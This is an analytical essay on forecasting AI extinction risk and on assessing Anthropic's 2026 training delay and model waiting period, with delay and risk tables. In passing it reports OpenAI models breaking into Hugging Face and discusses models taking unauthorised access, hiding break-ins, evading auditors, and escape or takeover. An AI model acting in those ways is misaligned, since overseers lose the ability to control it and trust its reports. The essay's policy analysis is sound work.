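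People who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about the long term than people who did badly, so a good record over three years gives little reason to prefer either the 3% or the 0.38% estimate. Short-term and long-term forecasting may take different skills, or 38 questions may be too few to show a connection.

Small changes of wording can matter more than expertise. In a survey of the public, people who gave their answers as odds ("one in so many") estimated the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. A Forecasting Research Institute employee was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller for tournament participants, who are more used to thinking about probabilities. That is plausible, but even a tenfold effect would be bigger than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. The institute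 also corrected the report described in its *Introducing LEAP*, about the panel that produced the 2026 forecasts, because it had asked people what the other panellists would say and then presented the answers as plain probabilities.

Asking AI systems doesn't provide an independent opinion. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. If so, the narrow range of answers doesn't show that the estimate is precise, and the models' agreement doesn't make it more likely to be right.

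AI systems might still be useful for comparing proposals, which matters because companies increasingly want them to direct safety research as well as carry it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well models could choose between two safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time, and the paper estimated that humans would agree 77% of the time.

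With only 92 pairs, luck could easily move a score by ten points in either direction, so even the best model may have been little better than chance. In November, Sarah Wang (2026) reported a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*). Newer models are much better at mathematics and programming, so this kind of judgement doesn't seem to improve automatically with ability. That same August, AI agents beat experienced researchers at fixing known alignment failures, but they received a score after each attempt that showed whether they were getting closer.

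People agree with the expert label only about three times in four, on a question with two possible answers. The labels could also be wrong, since nobody has yet seen which proposals make superintelligence safer. Estimating how many percentage points of risk a proposal would remove is much harder than choosing the better of two proposals. A single expert's estimate should therefore come with a wide range, and several experts should write down their estimates separately before discussing them.

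### Measurable substitutes for extinction

Since nobody can observe a change in extinction risk, people need to measure something else. The 2026 panel forecast one candidate, an event in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if it happened at all, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035.

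Such an event would be easy to recognise, but its connection to extinction risk isn't obvious. Forecasters thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. If a programming mistake caused a blackout that killed 50 people, we would learn little about whether AI systems seek power. The event might even lower the risk of extinction, because some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity. Such events are not much use as a substitute for measuring extinction risk if people can't agree whether more of them would be a good or bad sign.

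Measures closer to the danger are more promising. Companies could report how often their models take access nobody gave them, how long people take to notice, and how many deliberately misaligned models get past the auditors. Under a treaty, some inspectors could hide chips and see what share their colleagues find. Each measure corresponds to a stage in the chain, such as compliance or the effect on AI systems, so a good result would narrow one of the ranges.

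Whether a risk appears to have fallen can depend on how it is measured. Suppose a company records ten break-ins by its models during 10 million tasks one year and 30 during 100 million tasks the next. The number of break-ins has tripled, but the rate has fallen by 70%. The lower rate suggests that the models behave better, while the higher total means more chances for something to go badly wrong. A company should publish both figures, and somebody outside it should check the records, because the company could easily lower both by looking less carefully for break-ins.

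Small-scale experiments can test whether a safeguard causes an improvement. A company could add a new safeguard to a random half of its AI agents and compare the number of break-ins in each half after a month. Since chance alone decided which agents got the safeguard, any large difference is probably due to the safeguard. This is far better evidence than a comparison between a careful company that chose the safeguard and a careless one that didn't.

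If an experiment shows that a safeguard prevents break-ins, supporters would still have to argue that it lowers the risk of extinction, which means arguing that it would also work on a model clever enough to plan around it. They could test part of that argument by repeating the experiment on several generations of models. If the safeguard prevents 80% of break-ins by one model, 60% by the next and 30% by the one after, it would be unwise to expect much from it against a superintelligence. A steady 80% would be encouraging, though a model that hid its break-ins would produce the same figures.

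People can also test whether they could act in an emergency. A government could order a surprise drill in which every large AI company has to stop training, and time how long they take. If the companies took three weeks, any plan that relied on stopping them within a day would have to change.

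## A worked assessment: Anthropic's training delay and waiting period

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that if slowing down gave people "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, and they used the time to advance alignment, they could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help make later ones more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law requiring a similar wait, initially of 60 to 90 days.

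The September claim is hard to test because its terms are vague. "Seriously wrong" could mean anything from a huge cyberattack to extinction, Amodei doesn't define the critical level, and "greatly" could mean a cut of a quarter or nine-tenths. A reasonable precise version is that the risk of an AI takeover would fall by at least half if every leading developer took a year or two longer to reach AI that can do nearly all office work, and used the extra time for alignment. Testing this version means asking whether Anthropic's measures would gain a year and whether a year would halve the risk.

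Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about dangerous AI from them. Two things later made him want to slow down. AI began to advance much faster in the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Then OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, agents that were just as misaligned but more capable could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

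### How the measures slow research

Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. Pretraining is the first big stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. The delay is mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

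During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their algorithms and refining the models they already have. When the run starts, it will benefit from whatever they have learned. A six-week delay to one training run therefore delays AI progress by much less than six weeks.

The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement directly, by making each round of it take longer. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor, in a passage that Gould and Bostock (2026) quote in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.)

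Research continues during the wait because people can still use the previous model, which is usually only slightly worse. Suppose a new model does research twice as fast as the old one and would take 40 days to produce the next. During the 14 days when the new model can't be used for research, the old model does what the new one would have done in seven, so the next model arrives after 47 days instead of 40. If the new model were only 10% faster than the old one, the delay would be little more than a day.

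The wait has more effect when progress is very fast. If the new model could produce a successor in ten days, a seven-day wait would make the round 70% longer. At today's speed the effect must be modest. METR found in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, so even two weeks without AI help would set the company back only about a week.

A waiting period required by law would need tighter wording than a voluntary one. Amodei would apply the legal requirement to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might try to avoid it by making many small improvements. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests comparing each version with the last one that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up. The wait would start when the developer gave an auditor a digital fingerprint of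 the exact version. The proposal would also forbid nearly all internal use during the wait, apart from safety testing, whereas Anthropic has ruled out only capabilities research.

But she would let training continue. If the wait blocked training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate in the meantime.

### How much time they would gain

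The AI Futures Project estimated the delays with its forecasting model of AI progress. Lifland gives the delays to two milestones: a "superhuman AI researcher", which is as good at AI research as the top humans and can automate all of it, and "top-expert-dominating AI", which can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock used the same model but measured the delay to superintelligence.

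| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pretraining six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
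| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly speeds up its own development | About a year |

A 14-day wait can cause more than 14 days of delay because it applies repeatedly, and each late model delays the next one further. The delays are therefore longer for later milestones. In a cruder calculation, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*) assumes six more generations before people lose control and no progress during the waits, which gives 84 days of delay. The modelled figure is less than half that, mostly because the older models keep working during the waits.

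Lifland's figures for the legal wait assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. The figures for 14 days assume the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress. All the figures are medians of wide ranges, and he thinks the estimate for the training delay is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock's results fit well with his, but this is weak confirmation because both sets come from the same forecasting model.

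A different forecasting model could give very different dates. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model and varies how quickly AI gets better at judging whether a promising experiment will prove valuable in real use. In this version, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives in June 2027 if that judgement improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, and in February 2029 if it improves a sixth as fast. This 20-month difference is larger than the effect of any measure in the table, so "126 days" is no more precise than "a few months".

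The dates also affect whether Congress could act before the milestone. The AI Futures Project's median forecast for it is July 2027. If that is right, Congress would have about seven months to pass a law and bring it into force, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't start for 18 months even if Congress passed it tomorrow. On ronbodkin's slower forecast, there might be enough time. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects superintelligence around early 2028 if nobody slows down, and so recommends putting pressure on the companies and on California rather than waiting for Congress.

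### Why limiting research computing gains more

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power would gain about a year if the limit started in January 2027. The paper's example company uses 64% of its computing power for this research, so it would have to cut that share by about three-quarters. It could use the freed computing power to serve customers or do safety research.

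A limit like this continuously reduces the number of experiments, whereas a waiting period only temporarily removes the advantage of the newest model. To enforce it, each company would record every job on its chips, classify the jobs and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Larsen and Dean admit that many jobs would be hard to classify. They would count work that helps both safety and capabilities as capabilities research, which closes an obvious loophole but would put some useful alignment experiments under the limit.

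This is the only measure in the table that gains close to the "extra year or two" in Amodei's September essay. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use that time to put a longer-lasting policy in place.

A longer wait could also gain a year. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, developers would need to wait about six or seven months each time. They would probably need longer, because in Gould and Bostock's results each day of waiting gains less at 60 days than at 14. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially, and he also wants a law to hold back models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching progress on safety. So his whole plan might gain a year, even though his current numbers don't.

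### Whether more time would mean less risk

Amodei's claim also depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. An online commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) says that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of disaster at 15 to 25%. Suppose the risk of a takeover is 20% without any delay, and that every developer slows down equally. The last two columns use invented rates of progress in safety research:

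| Delay | Risk if each extra year removes a tenth of it | Risk if each extra year removes half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 days | 19.99% | 19.9% |
| 4 weeks | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 months | 19.3% | 15.9% |
| 1 year | 18.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 years | 16.2% | 5.0% |

Amodei is right that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk if each year removes half of it, but if each year removes only a tenth, even two years would cut it by less than a fifth. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and the August experiments with automated researchers partly support this, at least for known failures. Lifland doesn't think people are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research. Nobody has measured progress on that problem, so the experiments can't show which rate is closer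 to the truth.

Researchers would also probably learn more from a week studying a model just below the dangerous level than from a week studying today's models. This favours the waiting period over the training delay, because the waiting period would still apply when the models were at their most dangerous.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's safety and security staff can use a new model during the 14-day waiting period. This is another advantage of the wait, because for two weeks they would have a better tool than their colleagues who work on capabilities. Two weeks may be plenty of time to find and fix a familiar fault, but annawang points out that some problems take longer to appear, such as those involving large groups of agents or very long tasks. She would lengthen the wait as models improve.

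In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel proposes a different use of the wait, in which the public would use a model for at least 90 days before any company used it to build its successor. He thinks this would help developers find alignment problems and show governments what AI can do. He also argues that a model too dangerous for the public is certainly too dangerous to use for building the next one.

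That doesn't always follow. A well-aligned model could be dangerous to release because terrorists might trick it into helping them, and Anthropic's own researchers have no wish to do that. But Patel is right that a company whose monitoring is too weak for public use should hesitate to trust the same monitoring inside its data centres. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Under Patel's rule, it couldn't use those models to build their successors either.

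Parekh reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following. This could matter more than the delay. Suppose superintelligence is a year away, and the moves let a year of safety research remove 12% of the risk instead of 10%. The remaining risk would be 17.6% instead of 18%, a bigger improvement than four extra weeks of research would bring at the original rate.

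Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times. Most of them could have been trivial. For extinction risk, it matters whether it is now much harder for somebody to steal a dangerous model or for a model to escape, and we can't tell that from the number of fixes.

### Whether rivals would follow

When a company slows down, the world gains at most as much time as the company's lead over its nearest rival. If Anthropic is three weeks ahead and delays by four, a rival reaches the same point first and the world gains only three weeks.

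Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That seems inconsistent with a modelled delay of two or three days. He may be thinking of when Anthropic can finish its next big model, which matters commercially, while Lifland is estimating when dangerous capabilities arrive. But if the delay hardly slows the arrival of dangerous AI, Anthropic can't claim both that it sacrificed a lot in that race and that slowing down made the world much safer.

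Häggström objects most strongly to the gap between a 14-day wait and a 60-day one. Amodei wants the 60-day wait only if the law makes rivals do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. The Straits Times attributes the 14-day wait to pressure from competitors and investors.

The commenter who gave Amodei's estimate also defends his position. If there is an 80% chance that things go well with Anthropic in the lead and only a 60% chance with anybody else, stopping alone would double the risk from 20% to 40%. This is a decent argument against leaving the race, provided Anthropic is that much safer, but it isn't a reason to wait 14 days instead of 30. Anthropic could plausibly lose its lead by waiting 60 days, which Lifland estimates would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Waiting 30 days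 would set it back less.

Some critics think Anthropic should be trying to stop. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international deal, and to resume, slowly, only if China seems determined to race regardless. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If Christiano is right, a delay of a few weeks would make little difference. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great and safe AI is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible.

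The September claim is harder to defend, though, given his own estimate that American models lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months at most, with rare exceptions. The legal wait would take about four months, so the United States would probably still be ahead afterward. A delay of a year or two would use up the whole lead, unless an American slowdown also slowed China or the two countries made a deal. International coordination is the third step of his plan, but Lifland notes that the November essay says little about it and seems to suggest that slowing down at home could make the risk very small.

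### What the measures are worth as practice and as a signal

Even a wait that gains little time could show whether waiting periods work. Anthropic would have to decide when a model has finished training, which models count as frontier models and which research counts as improving capabilities. Lawmakers would have to settle the same questions to write a law. The METR staff who now work inside the company could check whether people follow the rule, and Anthropic could publish how much the wait slowed its research, which would be better evidence than any forecast. Lifland also values the 14 days partly as practice. Parekh says that Anthropic describes the steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company could drop them when they became more burdensome.

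Amodei hopes that rivals will copy good practices in a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's own safety practices are still far from good enough, so encouraging rivals to compete on both safety and capabilities does more harm than good.

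A signal is more convincing when the sender has to give something up to send it. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered if Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next six weeks refining them anyway. Nobody outside the company can rule that out, although somebody inside might well expose a fake delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster, though share prices move for many reasons.

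Anthropic's rivals show some sign of listening. Parekh says that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed with the September essay within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. However, agreeing with an essay does not commit a company to anything. It would be good evidence that Anthropic's example had worked if another leading company adopted its own waiting period and let outsiders check it.

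### A verdict on each measure

These are the strongest claims that the evidence supports. The risk figures assume that the chance of an AI takeover would be 20% without the measures and that safety research removes between a tenth and a half of the risk each year. Extinction risk would fall by less than takeover risk, because people would survive some takeovers.

- *The training delay:* Compared with starting in November, starting pretraining in January delays dangerous AI at Anthropic by less than a week. The lost time lowers takeover risk by about 0.1 percentage points at most. Better security and alignment could lower it by more, but nobody has published an estimate.
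- *The 14-day wait:* If every leading developer kept to it from January 2027, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later than without it, and takeover risk would fall by between 0.2 and 1 point. If Anthropic waits alone, the reduction could be zero, and the risk could rise if a less careful company took the lead.
- *The legal wait:* If a 60-day wait bound all the leading American companies from January 2027, and China didn't overtake them, superintelligence would arrive about four months later and takeover risk would fall from 20% to between 16% and 19%. Congress is very unlikely to act that quickly, and a later start would gain less.
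- *The 15% limit on research computing:* On the same conditions, it would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year and lower takeover risk to between 10% and 18%. Only the most optimistic end of that range would make Amodei's September claim true, and the limit would probably use up America's lead over China.
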